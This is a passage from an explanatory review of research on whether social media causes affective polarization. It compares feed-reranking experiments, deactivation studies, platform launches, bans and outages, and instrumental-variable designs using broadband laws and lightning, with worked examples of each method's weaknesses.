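Because users had chosen their original feeds, researchers would need another experiment to test whether earlier exposure to the algorithm caused the difference. They could randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed, wait a few months, and then randomly switch some of them. Meta's chronological-feed experiment tested only the effect of removing ranking for people who had used it for years.

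### Reordering posts with a browser extension

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific hypothesis, that feeds polarize people by showing them posts that express hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour.

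Researchers built a browser extension that intercepted X posts before they reached the user's screen. A language model identified hostile or undemocratic posts, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. People who saw fewer of these posts became warmer towards the other party, by 2.1 points according to Stray and colleagues, and people who saw more of them became colder. The opposite results in the two groups are good evidence that the content itself mattered, although ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

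Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension sent the first 30 to 50 posts in a participant's feed to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. They compared a control group with groups assigned to five alternative algorithms, with 9,386 people in total. Research teams had proposed most of the algorithms in a competition.

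The fall of 0.027 s.d. in their index of affective polarization was an average across all five algorithms (*P* < 0.05). Two algorithms had statistically significant effects individually. One moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down, and reduced the index by 0.042 s.d. The other added posts from credible news outlets with a range of political leanings, and reduced it by 0.044 s.d., but did not measurably improve participants' knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

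The main weakness is that many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis includes only those who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The final survey received 3,739 responses. If an algorithm annoyed its most partisan users and they left during the first week, the remaining group would look less polarized even if nobody had become less polarized. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences in dropout between the groups, which makes this less likely.

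### How the effects compare

In the table, a negative number means that affective polarization fell.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change to what people saw | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 17,635 | 2 months | Offer of news from the opposing side instead of one's own | −0.03 s.d. (−0.58 points) |
| Meta, chronological feed | Over 20,000 per platform | 3 months | Chronological feed instead of ranked | None detected |
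| Meta, reshares | About 23,000 | 3 months | No reshared posts | None detected |
| Meta, like-minded sources | About 23,000 | 3 months | A third less like-minded content | None detected |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 19,857 | 5 weeks | No Facebook | −0.031 s.d., not significant after correction |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 15,585 | 5 weeks | No Instagram | −0.030 s.d., not significant |
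| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Ranked feed instead of chronological | −0.004 s.d., not significant (index includes party identification) |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Chronological feed instead of ranked | +0.002 s.d., not significant (same index) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days | Fewer hostile or undemocratic posts | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
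| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | −0.027 s.d. (−1.5 points) |

Allcott and colleagues and Stray and colleagues obtained almost the same estimates but describe them very differently. Allcott and colleagues report an effect close to zero, while Stray and colleagues report that better ranking reduces polarization. The two teams differed mainly in how they tested for significance and what they considered a meaningful effect. Someone who read only the abstracts could think that changing a feed reduces polarization more than leaving Facebook does, but the estimates don't support this.

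The effects in points are also not directly comparable. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Levy's 0.96, but 0.96 is the effect on people who subscribed to the outlets. The effect on everyone who received an offer, 0.58, is a better comparison. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points is an effect on warmth towards the other party, whereas Levy and Stray and colleagues report effects on the gap between the parties.

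Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would undo about a year and a half of growth. A study of a few thousand people could not reliably detect an effect that small.

These results can be used to check quasi-experimental studies. If a study of a two-day outage reported a fall of 0.3 s.d., ten times the effect of five weeks without Facebook, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the design. A large estimate would be more plausible for a platform's arrival in a country, which can involve years of exposure and changes in how politicians and journalists behave. None of the experiments measured such effects.

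### Why there are so few

Companies routinely test changes to their feeds on random groups of users. Twitter, for example, left a random group on the chronological feed when it introduced ranking. But *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies rarely disclose these tests and that outside researchers mostly lack the access to run their own. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) says that an experiment on a platform's features generally needs the company's cooperation, which is rare.

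Cooperation with a platform also raises doubts about independence. In the 2020 project, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but the company decided whether the project would happen. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, titled his assessment *Independence by Permission*. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it.

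Large experiments are also expensive. Payments for staying off the platforms would have totalled about $2.1 million if everyone in the main deactivation samples had complied, and each participant could earn another $45 for completing surveys. Recruitment was difficult even with Meta's help. The company invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate, and 19,857 ended up in the main sample. Such volunteers may respond differently to deactivation than people who would not give up Facebook for $150.

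Researchers can use browser extensions to change people's feeds without the platform's permission, but the extensions leave phone apps unchanged, and most people use social media on their phones. The estimated effect is therefore probably smaller than it would be if the company made the change everywhere. The sample is also limited to people who use these platforms on a computer and are willing to install software that reads their feeds.

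Experiments run without the company's help also have limited data. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used. They recorded the contents of feeds only for the few hundred people who installed an extension, and they could not know whether X changed its algorithm during the experiment. Access to data has also worsened in some cases. Bagchi and colleagues report that since 2022 Facebook has not updated the dataset they used.

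### What European law allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. Article 40 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and provides two kinds of access.

Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and their like counts, but they have had trouble getting it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide this access.

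Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. For most of the large platforms, this is Ireland's regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse and elections. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

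Examples in the rules of data that researchers can request are records of what individual users saw and the results of companies' own tests of new features. Both would be very useful for natural experiments, because a researcher who knew which users received a new ranking system first, and what appeared in their feeds, would no longer have to treat everyone with potential access as exposed.

Article 40 covers researchers' access to data, but it does not require a company to change anyone's feed or assign users at random at a researcher's request. Its focus on risks in the EU also makes it poorly suited to studying American voters, who took part in every experiment in the table.

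Article 38 of the same law may be more useful for experiments. It requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use personal data to predict what a user will like (profiling). Researchers could therefore randomly assign Europeans to one version or the other and pay them to use it, as Gauthier and colleagues did with users on X, without asking the company.

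### Experiments on open platforms

On some newer platforms, researchers can change the feed themselves. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe open platforms as systems in which outsiders can replace parts such as the app, the ranking algorithm or the moderation service. Their main example is Bluesky, a network similar to X that runs on a public set of technical rules called the AT Protocol.

Anyone can create a feed for Bluesky. When a user opens it, Bluesky gets an ordered list of posts from the creator's server. A researcher who runs such a server can randomly assign participants to different rankings. Because the server ranks the posts, the experiment also works in the phone app, which a browser extension can't change.

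A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University tested feeds on Bluesky over the eight weeks surrounding the 2024 US presidential election. Ranking posts by predicted engagement, as most large platforms do, increased how much toxic and emotionally charged political content people saw. A more diverse ranking reduced this exposure without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). These results concern exposure, which may or may not change affective polarization.

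Researchers on Bluesky still control only part of what people see. Participants can switch to another feed at any time, and they may spend most of their day on other platforms. Bluesky's users are also a small and fairly left-leaning group, so it may be hard to recruit enough Republicans to study hostility between the parties. Researchers there test their own version of engagement-based ranking, which may behave differently from the ones Meta and X use. To learn about those companies' systems, researchers still mostly depend on changes the companies make for their own reasons.

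## Comparing places and periods when a platform arrives, is banned or goes down

Companies launch platforms in some places before others, governments occasionally block them, and servers break down. These events change access for a whole campus, region or country at once, so studies of them can include effects that spread from person to person, which experiments on scattered individuals mostly leave out. Researchers usually analyse such events with difference-in-differences. The calculation is easy, but it is harder to find a comparison group whose change over time is a believable substitute for how the exposed group would have changed without the event.

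### Subtracting twice

Suppose a platform launches in one region but not in a neighboring one, and surveys measure the average thermometer gap in both regions before and after the launch.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the platform | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Region without it | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The researcher first chooses the two regions, preferably before looking at the outcome. The unexposed region should resemble the exposed one in its politics and media, and its residents must have had no easy way to use the platform. The researcher then plots the gap in both regions for as many earlier years as the surveys cover, to check whether it moved in parallel. After this check, the researcher subtracts "before" from "after" within each region, which removes the effect of anything permanent about that region, such as an older population. Subtracting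 the unexposed region's change from the exposed region's then removes the effect of anything that moved both equally, such as a national election. If the gap grew by 6 points in the exposed region and 3 points in the unexposed one, the estimate is 6 − 3 = 3 points.

This result would not hold if the two regions had been on different trends before the launch. Suppose a survey one equal interval earlier had found a gap of 34 in the region that later got the platform and 37 in the other. The gap in the first region was then already growing by 3 points more per period than in the other region. If that trend had continued, it would have reached 46 without the platform, so the effect would be zero. A researcher with only the survey taken just before the launch would have missed this, because the gap was exactly 40 in both regions at that point.

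With several rounds of surveys, the researcher can run an event study, which estimates the difference between the groups separately for each period before and after the launch:

*Y*(*i*,*t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + sum over *k* of *β*(*k*) × *D*(*i*,*t*,*k*) + error

Here *Y* is the gap in place *i* at time *t*, *a* is a constant for each place, *b* is a constant for each period, and *D* equals 1 if the place is exposed and *k* periods away from its launch. The sum leaves out the last period before the launch, so each *β* compares the difference between the groups in one period with the difference in that omitted period. In the example with the extra survey, *β* is −3 in the earliest period and +3 after the launch. On a graph, these values form a straight line through the launch date, which suggests that an existing trend continued.

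Flat estimates before the launch support the parallel trends assumption, but only if they are precise. If each one has a margin of error of 4 points, a drift of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement, as Dean Eckles points out in the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Suppose the gap rises from 40 to 48 in the exposed region and from 20 to 24 in the other. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of 4 points. But both gaps grew by 20%, so a researcher who expected equal percentage growth would find no effect. Researchers can't tell from the data which expectation is right, so groups that start at similar levels make a more convincing comparison.

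### When places get the platform at different dates

Platforms usually spread over several years, as did 3G mobile internet. For a long time, researchers analysed such cases with a two-way fixed effects regression, which has a constant for every place, a constant for every period and a single coefficient for having the platform. This method can fail badly when the effect grows over time.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
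|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (platform from year 1) | 40 | 42 | 46 |
| Town B (platform from year 2) | 40 | 40 | 42 |

Without the platform, both towns would have stayed at 40. The platform adds 2 points in its first year and 6 by its second. Its average effect over the three town-years with the platform is therefore 3.3 points, but the regression estimate is exactly zero.

It does so because it averages two comparisons. Between years 0 and 1, Town A gets the platform and Town B does not, which gives 2 − 0 = 2. Between years 1 and 2, Town B gets the platform and the regression uses Town A as the comparison, because A's access did not change. But A's gap is still growing because of the platform, so the calculation is 2 − 4 = −2. With more towns the weights differ, and the estimate may be too small or even have the wrong sign.

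Several teams of econometricians, including Callaway and Sant'Anna, and Sun and Abraham, have developed estimators that avoid this. They compare places that have the platform only with places that do not have it yet or never get it. They calculate a separate effect for each group of places and each period, and then average the results. For the two towns, they would use only the first comparison and estimate a first-year effect of 2. They could not estimate an effect for year 2, because both towns have the platform by then. The newer estimators still rely on parallel trends, so they do not help if polarization was already changing differently in early and late places.

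### Facebook's spread across US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges in stages until September 2006, when it admitted the general public. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health. They found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

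The study did not measure polarization, but its design has advantages that would also be useful in a political study. Students joined quickly once their college had access, and students at colleges still waiting for access had few similar services to use. The estimate covers everyone on a campus, including students who were affected only because their friends had joined. It also covers up to two and a half years of exposure, compared with five weeks in Meta's deactivation experiment.

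Eckles's criticism concerns the order of the launches. Facebook started with elite universities and reached community colleges much later. It also gave priority to colleges where a rival service seemed likely to appear. The survey's owner restricted data on individual colleges for privacy reasons, so Braghieri and colleagues could only compare four groups, defined by the semester in which Facebook arrived. Students in the earliest group had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the difference was about as large as the estimated effect.

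The result also depends on including both the earliest and latest groups. Without the earliest, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) and is not statistically significant. The study therefore relies on the assumption that students at places like Harvard and Duke would have changed in parallel with students at community colleges.

In reply, Braghieri and colleagues said that dropping the earliest group could make the estimate too low, because those students had the longest exposure and perhaps a higher risk of mental illness. Eckles answered that a higher risk is a reason to doubt parallel trends for that group. Both sides agree that the drop from 0.085 to 0.059 could be due to chance. The paper also compares students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time. This avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges, although Eckles notes that it has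 its own weaknesses.

The choice of estimator also affected the result. In the comments under the post, Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who observed that the older regression showed no clear effect after Facebook's arrival, whereas the newer estimators did. We would expect this difference from the example of the two towns if the harm grew with exposure. A researcher who had done the same study a few years earlier might therefore have concluded that Facebook was harmless.

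In *The Long-term Effects of Expanding Social Capital via Social Media*, a draft they describe as preliminary and incomplete, Armona and Bailey (2025) used the same launches to study friendships among 1.38 million Facebook users who attended these colleges. Each extra year of access during college was associated with 9.3% more Facebook friends in later years, and with networks that were less local and less divided by gender. They also found that more selective colleges got Facebook earlier, which supports Eckles's concern. More varied friendships might reduce hostility between parties or give people more opponents to argue with, so the direction of any effect on polarization is hard to infer from these results.

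A researcher could estimate that effect directly with a yearly survey of political attitudes that recorded each student's college. The researcher would still learn little about feed ranking, because Facebook in those years had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content.

### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

Bans reverse the comparison, because people lose a platform they already use. In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VKontakte (VK), a Russian network similar to Facebook and one of the most popular sites in Ukraine. Users could still legally reach it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides a user's location by sending traffic through a server elsewhere.

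Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, studied how Ukraine's ban changed the number of posts on users' VK pages. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, so the ban did not apply there. Golovchenko therefore compared Crimean users with users on the Ukrainian mainland within 50 km of the border. Activity in the two areas had followed similar trends before the ban, and ordinary users had little warning of it.

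At least 90% of the mainland users were still logging on a month later, but they posted much less. Users with strong ties to Russia cut back at least as much as other users. Golovchenko concludes that inconvenience mattered more than politics, since even the few extra seconds it took to start a VPN made people use the site less.

The comparison is vulnerable to interference, which occurs when one person's exposure affects another person's outcome. Crimean users probably had friends on the mainland and may have posted less once those friends did. If so, the unexposed group was also partly affected, and the estimate understates the true effect on posting.

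Other figures make the ban look more effective. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* cites the Ukrainian research group Watcher, which found that VK lost 3.7 million users in Ukraine in the two weeks after the announcement, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. The two findings may be compatible, because Watcher's count covers the whole country and someone who logs on once, a month later, is not necessarily still a regular user.

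In *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, a study for a NATO research centre, Dek, Kononova and Marchenko examined more than 300,000 profiles to see who remained on VK after the ban. They found that active users had fallen to about a third and that the remaining users were more closely connected, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). The ban may have radicalized the people who stayed, or the moderate users may have left.

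### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X from 30 August to 8 October 2024, after the company refused to remove accounts that the court said were spreading misinformation and then left itself without a legal representative in the country. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of the consequences, but it measures posting on X rather than polarization among Brazilians.

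Researchers followed 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December and estimated each user's ideology from the news sites they had shared before the ban. They used an event study to compare right-leaning with left-leaning users. During the ban, the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning activity was 5.8 times its June level. For example, if each group had posted 100 times a day in June and left-leaning users fell to 10 posts during the ban, right-leaning users would have fallen to 58.

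About 9% of users did not return to X during the study period. The true share may be higher, because the team could not collect the posts of people who had deleted their accounts.

This difference-in-differences design has no unexposed group, since both sides lost legal access on the same day. It shows how differently the two sides responded, but not how losing X affected either one. The abstract of *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* suggests that such bans may deepen polarization. That goes further than the data, which don't measure what users thought of each other. X became more right-wing during the ban largely because left-leaning users stopped posting.

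The shift may also have been less lasting than the study's term for it, a "sorting ratchet", implies. *The partisan effects of social media bans*, a summary of the study posted on another researcher's website, gives the median ideology of the news shared on X as 0.27 before the ban, 1.26 during it and 0.30 afterwards, an almost complete reversal. Right-leaning users' share of likes reversed less, rising from about 73% to 90% and then falling to around 80%.

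In an earlier presentation, *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (2025), Ventura and colleagues contrast their result with Golovchenko's. Using a VPN was legal in Ukraine, but in Brazil the court threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day for using one to reach X (Gazeta do Povo, *X/Twitter is banned from Brazil in the middle of an electoral race*). Continuing to post therefore became a public act of defiance, which would appeal mainly to people who opposed the court.

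### Why the timing of a ban matters

A study of the ban's effect on Brazilians' attitudes would need a comparison group that kept X, such as people in neighbouring countries. The court also acted in the middle of a political conflict, which could itself have made people more hostile, and better data could not separate that effect from the ban's.

Brazil's ban on X began about a month before municipal elections, and supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro turned "censorship" into a campaign issue, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's Right-Wing Allies Seize on Brazil X Ban Heading Into Elections* (2024). In a survey reported in Gazeta do Povo's *Brazilians see political motivation behind X shutdown*, 55.1% called the ban an abuse of power and 44% called it justified. Even people who never had an X account could become angrier at the other side over the ban. If researchers compared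 Brazil with Argentina or Chile, their estimate of the effect of losing X would include that anger.

According to the summary of Ventura and colleagues' study, right-leaning and left-leaning users began to diverge in mid-August, as the legal dispute escalated and before the block took effect. An event study can reveal such early movement, but it cannot measure how much of the later change the dispute would have caused by itself.

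Comparing Brazilian towns where many people used X with towns where few did would remove the influence of anything that affected the whole country equally. But people in the towns with many users probably also cared most about the ban. A block would make a more convincing case if it happened for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a tax dispute, or if a court imposed it in only some regions.

### Evasion and movement to other platforms

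Some people still use a platform after it is banned. FGV Comunicação Rio, a Brazilian research centre, counted an average of 616,000 political posts a day on X in the month before the suspension and 140,000 a day in its first week. Its report, *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma*, counted 82,000 active accounts a day in that week. In the survey reported by Gazeta do Povo, 28.6% of respondents had used X regularly before the ban, and 5.6% said they still reached it through a VPN. The real figure may be higher, since saying yes amounted to admitting to breaking a court order.

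When some people evade a ban, the average change across the population understates the effect on those who lost the platform. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults use a platform and a third of them keep using it through a VPN after a ban, so only 20% of adults lose it. If the average thermometer gap falls by 0.3 points more than in a comparison country, the effect on those who lost the platform, known as a complier effect, is a fall of 0.3 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5 points. This calculation is valid only if the ban affected people only by taking the platform from them, which is hard to believe in Brazil's case.

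Many people who leave a platform move to another. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of Bluesky's network, found that new Bluesky accounts jumped when Brazil blocked X, and FGV reports that users also moved to Threads. The estimated effect would therefore depend on what people used instead, as in Meta's deactivation experiment.

### Outages

Technical failures avoid the problem of political timing because they aren't planned around election campaigns. The best-known study that uses them, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* by Müller and Schwarz, examines attacks on refugees in Germany, which measure violence rather than polarization. The figures here come from the 2019 draft, and the revised version was published in 2021.

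The draft covers 3,335 incidents, including arson, assault and damage to refugee homes, in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. Müller and Schwarz measured online hostility by counting the posts each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD that contained the German word for refugee. They measured local exposure by the share of residents who were active on that page.

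In weeks with many posts about refugees on the AfD's Facebook page, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities where more people used the page. In a municipality with one standard deviation more users, the extra rise between a week with few such posts and a week with many was about 35% of the average attack rate. But towns with many AfD supporters on Facebook might react more strongly to any news about refugees, wherever people heard it.

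Outages offer a way to check whether the posts are responsible, because they stop people from seeing the posts while newspapers and television still cover refugees and the town itself stays the same. Müller and Schwarz therefore added outages as a third difference. The extra rise in high-use towns disappeared both when Facebook failed across Germany, which happened eight times, and when a municipality had a severe local internet outage, which happened 313 times.

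Several checks support their interpretation. Posts on the AfD page about other topics, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks. The results were similar when they measured Facebook use by activity on the page of the chocolate spread Nutella, which has no obvious politics. They also created 500 sets of false outages at random. Only about 3% gave as strong a result as the real internet outages, and about 5% as strong as the real Facebook outages.

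The size of the effects is much less believable. In the draft, attacks per asylum seeker were about 40% lower in weeks with a Facebook outage. But widespread social media outages had never lasted more than a day, according to van Sambeek (2023), *Measuring the Effect of Social Media Usage on Polarization*. Even if a one-day outage had prevented every attack that day, the weekly total would have fallen by only about a seventh, or 14%. Either the effect lasted well beyond the outage, or the eight outage weeks were calmer for other reasons. The second explanation is especially hard to rule out because the 40% comes from a simple comparison of weeks.

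The internet outages lasted at least a day and sometimes much longer, so their length is less of a problem. But attacks were rare. The average municipality had 0.0067 per week, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally contain about two. The draft's estimate that internet outages reduced attacks by 70% therefore depends on one or two attacks that did not happen. Müller and Schwarz have reasonable evidence that Facebook helped spread violence that had other causes, which is all they claim, but their percentages are a poor basis for predicting what a ban would achieve.

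Van Sambeek, then a student at the London School of Economics, applied the idea to an outcome closer to affective polarization. The study used outages of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat between 2018 and 2022, and measured how hostile Twitter replies were in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It found no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because the language model that scored the replies was imprecise and the sample included only the roughly 2% of tweets with a location attached. Outages on other platforms may also temporarily change who uses Twitter.

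A survey already under way when an outage began would avoid this last problem. Researchers could compare people interviewed just before the outage with people interviewed during it or just after, if the outage did not affect who answered. They would need a very large sample, since even five weeks without Facebook changed affective polarization by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

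## Using the cost of internet infrastructure as an instrument

Outages are short, so researchers can learn little from them about how years of internet access change a population. To study that, they have used differences in the cost of building networks. Companies usually connect the cheapest areas first, and some causes of low cost, such as flat ground or a lack of thunderstorms, seem unrelated to politics. A researcher can use one of these as an instrument for internet access.

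### How an instrument works

Suppose that some regions have a rule that makes it cheaper to lay cable, and that they are otherwise just like regions without it. The researcher compares the two kinds of region twice:

- The first stage is the rule's effect on access. If 70% of households have internet access in regions with the rule and 50% in the others, the first stage is 0.2.
- The reduced form is the rule's effect on the outcome, regardless of who has access. If the average thermometer gap is 0.5 points larger in regions with the rule, the reduced form is 0.5.

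The estimated effect of access is the reduced form divided by the first stage, or 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 points. An example with 100 households shows the reason for dividing.

| Type of household | Number | Access without the rule | Access with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Compliers | 20 | No | Yes |
| Never-takers | 30 | No | No |

The rule changes access only for the 20 compliers. If it affects polarization only through access, those 20 must account for the whole difference. An average difference of 0.5 points across 100 households is 50 points in total, or an average of 2.5 points per complier. The effect may be different for always-takers and never-takers.

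With control variables, the researcher runs the same two comparisons as regressions:

access = *π* × instrument + controls + error

polarization = *γ* × instrument + controls + error

The estimate is *γ* ÷ *π*. It has a causal interpretation under four assumptions:

- Relevance: the instrument changes access, so *π* is not zero.
- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to other causes of polarization, as it would be if a lottery had decided which regions got the rule.
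- Exclusion restriction: the instrument affects polarization only through access.
- Monotonicity: no household gives up the internet because of the rule.

Researchers can check relevance directly, but they mostly have to argue for the other assumptions. The exclusion restriction is usually the hardest to defend. Suppose the rule also made it cheaper to deliver cable television, and partisan news channels produced 0.2 of the 0.5 points. Then only 0.3 points came through internet access, and the true effect is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 points instead of 2.5.

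*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) shows that this error grows as the first stage gets weaker. In the example, the other route adds 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 point to the estimate. If the rule had raised access by only 0.05, the other route would have added 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 points.

Even a lottery would not guarantee the exclusion restriction. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) gives the example of doctors' letters that encourage patients to get a flu vaccine. Patients who would have had the vaccine anyway may respond to the letter by taking other precautions that affect their health. Similarly, cheaper construction might give always-takers a faster connection, so they would use the internet more even though their "access" had not changed. The calculation would then wrongly attribute the result to the compliers.

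### Right-of-way laws and broadband

A US company that wants to lay cable under a street or park needs permission, known as a right of way. A 1996 federal law gave municipalities control over these permissions, and states then passed differing laws on how much municipalities could charge and what conditions they could set. Lelkes and colleagues used an index of these state laws as an instrument for broadband access. The index combines 52 indicators, and a higher score means building is cheaper. All of the laws predated 2002.

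The researchers did not know which people had broadband at home, so they used federal records to count the broadband providers in each county. This is a reasonable substitute because, in another survey they cite, 22% of people subscribed to broadband in ZIP codes with one to three providers, compared with almost 45% in ZIP codes with 20 or more.

Lelkes and colleagues took the outcome from large telephone surveys during the 2004 and 2008 presidential campaigns. After they excluded independents, 114,803 respondents remained. Each had rated both candidates from 0 to 10 on favourability and on traits such as trustworthiness. They subtracted each person's ratings of the other party's candidate from the ratings of their own party's candidate, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means someone rated both candidates equally. These ratings concern politicians, not ordinary supporters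 of the other party, so they measure affective polarization only indirectly. In a 2012 survey, the correlation between ratings of candidates and ratings of parties was 0.80.

In the first stage, a 10% higher score on the index was associated with about 0.5% more internet providers. In the reduced form, partisans were more hostile in states where construction was cheaper. Lelkes and colleagues estimate that if every state had adopted the least restrictive laws, the average hostility score would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67.

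The reported effect of roughly 2 percentage points corresponds to a rise in the score from 0.65 to 0.67. On the original 0-to-10 scale, a score of 0.65 means that people rated their own candidate 3 points higher than the other, and 0.67 means 3.4 points higher. On a 0-to-100 thermometer, the gap would rise by 4 points, from 30 to 34, rather than by 2. That is about 0.11 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook for five weeks.

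The figure of 2 percentage points is hard to reproduce from the published coefficient. Hostility rises by 0.003 for each one-unit increase in the log of the index, so a rise of 0.02 would require the index to grow several hundredfold. The index could grow that much only if a typical state scored very close to zero.

The final published estimate is also smaller than the other two results imply. Dividing the reduced form (0.003) by the first stage (0.053) gives about 0.057, but the published effect is 0.032 (standard error 0.014). This may be because the first stage weights every county equally, while the other two regressions weight every respondent equally. However, Lelkes and colleagues say their first-stage results are the same either way.

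Their calculation for the growth of broadband is easier to follow. The average number of providers in a county rose by 64% between 2004 and 2008. Multiplying 0.032 by the logarithm of 1.64 gives 0.016, which they round to 0.02.

### How well the broadband study holds up

The laws differ only between states, so the first stage has an effective sample of 48, despite the 114,803 respondents. With so few states, a handful of unusual ones could produce a relationship by chance, and it is difficult to test whether the laws are unrelated to other causes of polarization.

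Lelkes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the index and a state's ideology, income, education or governor's party. Adding individual and county controls barely changed the reduced-form estimate, as we would expect if the laws were close to random.

The most relevant check uses a survey from 2000, before most people had broadband, when hostility should not yet have been higher in states with cheaper construction. The relationship was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.25), but its coefficient was 0.005. If that is on the same scale as the main result, it is larger than the 0.003 that Lelkes and colleagues attribute to broadband. The test therefore cannot rule out that these states were already more polarized.

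The second instrument was terrain, because networks cost more to build on steep or mountainous land. Terrain varies between counties, which gives a much larger effective sample. The estimated effect was 0.02 with 21 categories of landform and 0.015 with average slope, compared with 0.032 with the laws. All three estimates were statistically significant.

This makes it less likely that a few unusual states produced the result, but it does not establish the exclusion restriction. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that instruments can give similar estimates even when the restriction fails. For example, flat land and permissive laws might both have made cable television cheaper to provide, bringing Fox News to more people. Terrain also influences where cities grow and what work people do, both of which affect politics. The study adjusts for population density, income and race, but its estimate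 then depends on having measured the right differences, and an instrument is supposed to avoid that dependence.

### Lightning and mobile internet

Researchers have also studied 3G, the first generation of mobile networks that let people browse the internet on their phones. Lightning damages mobile equipment and makes networks more expensive to maintain, so companies tend to expand more slowly where lightning is frequent. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) used lightning frequency as an instrument for 3G expansion in a study of 840,537 people in 116 countries. They found that 3G reduced approval of governments. This is different from polarization, because supporters of every party may become unhappy with the same government.

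*Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (Melnikov, 2023) applies the design to the United States. It combines yearly maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of 1,765,114 people in 31,499 ZIP codes between 2008 and 2017. Respondents described their political views on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, so the study measures ideological polarization. The polls did not record how people felt about the other party.

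Melnikov's main analysis is a difference-in-differences that uses the dates when ZIP codes got 3G. Lightning serves as a further check.

### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

The abstract describes changes among "Democratic voters" and "Republican voters", but the main equation classifies people by how their county voted in the 2008 presidential election, not by their own party. A Republican in a county that the Democrat, Barack Obama, won easily therefore counts towards the Democratic result. Melnikov chose this measure because 3G could not have affected a vote that had already taken place.

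A second equation uses each respondent's own party. The table gives the estimated effects of full 3G coverage in percentage points. In the whole sample, 23.4% of respondents called themselves liberal or very liberal, and 42.0% conservative or very conservative.

| Group | Liberal or very liberal | Conservative or very conservative |
|---|---|---|
| **By county, 2008 vote** | | |
| Obama won by at least 30 points | +1.3 | −1.6 |
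| Obama won by 10 to 30 points | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| Margin below 10 points | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Obama lost by 10 to 30 points | −0.7 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Obama lost by at least 30 points | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.5 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| **By the respondent's own party** | | |
| Democrats | +5.1 | −1.7 |
| Independents | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Republicans | −3.5 | +2.0 |

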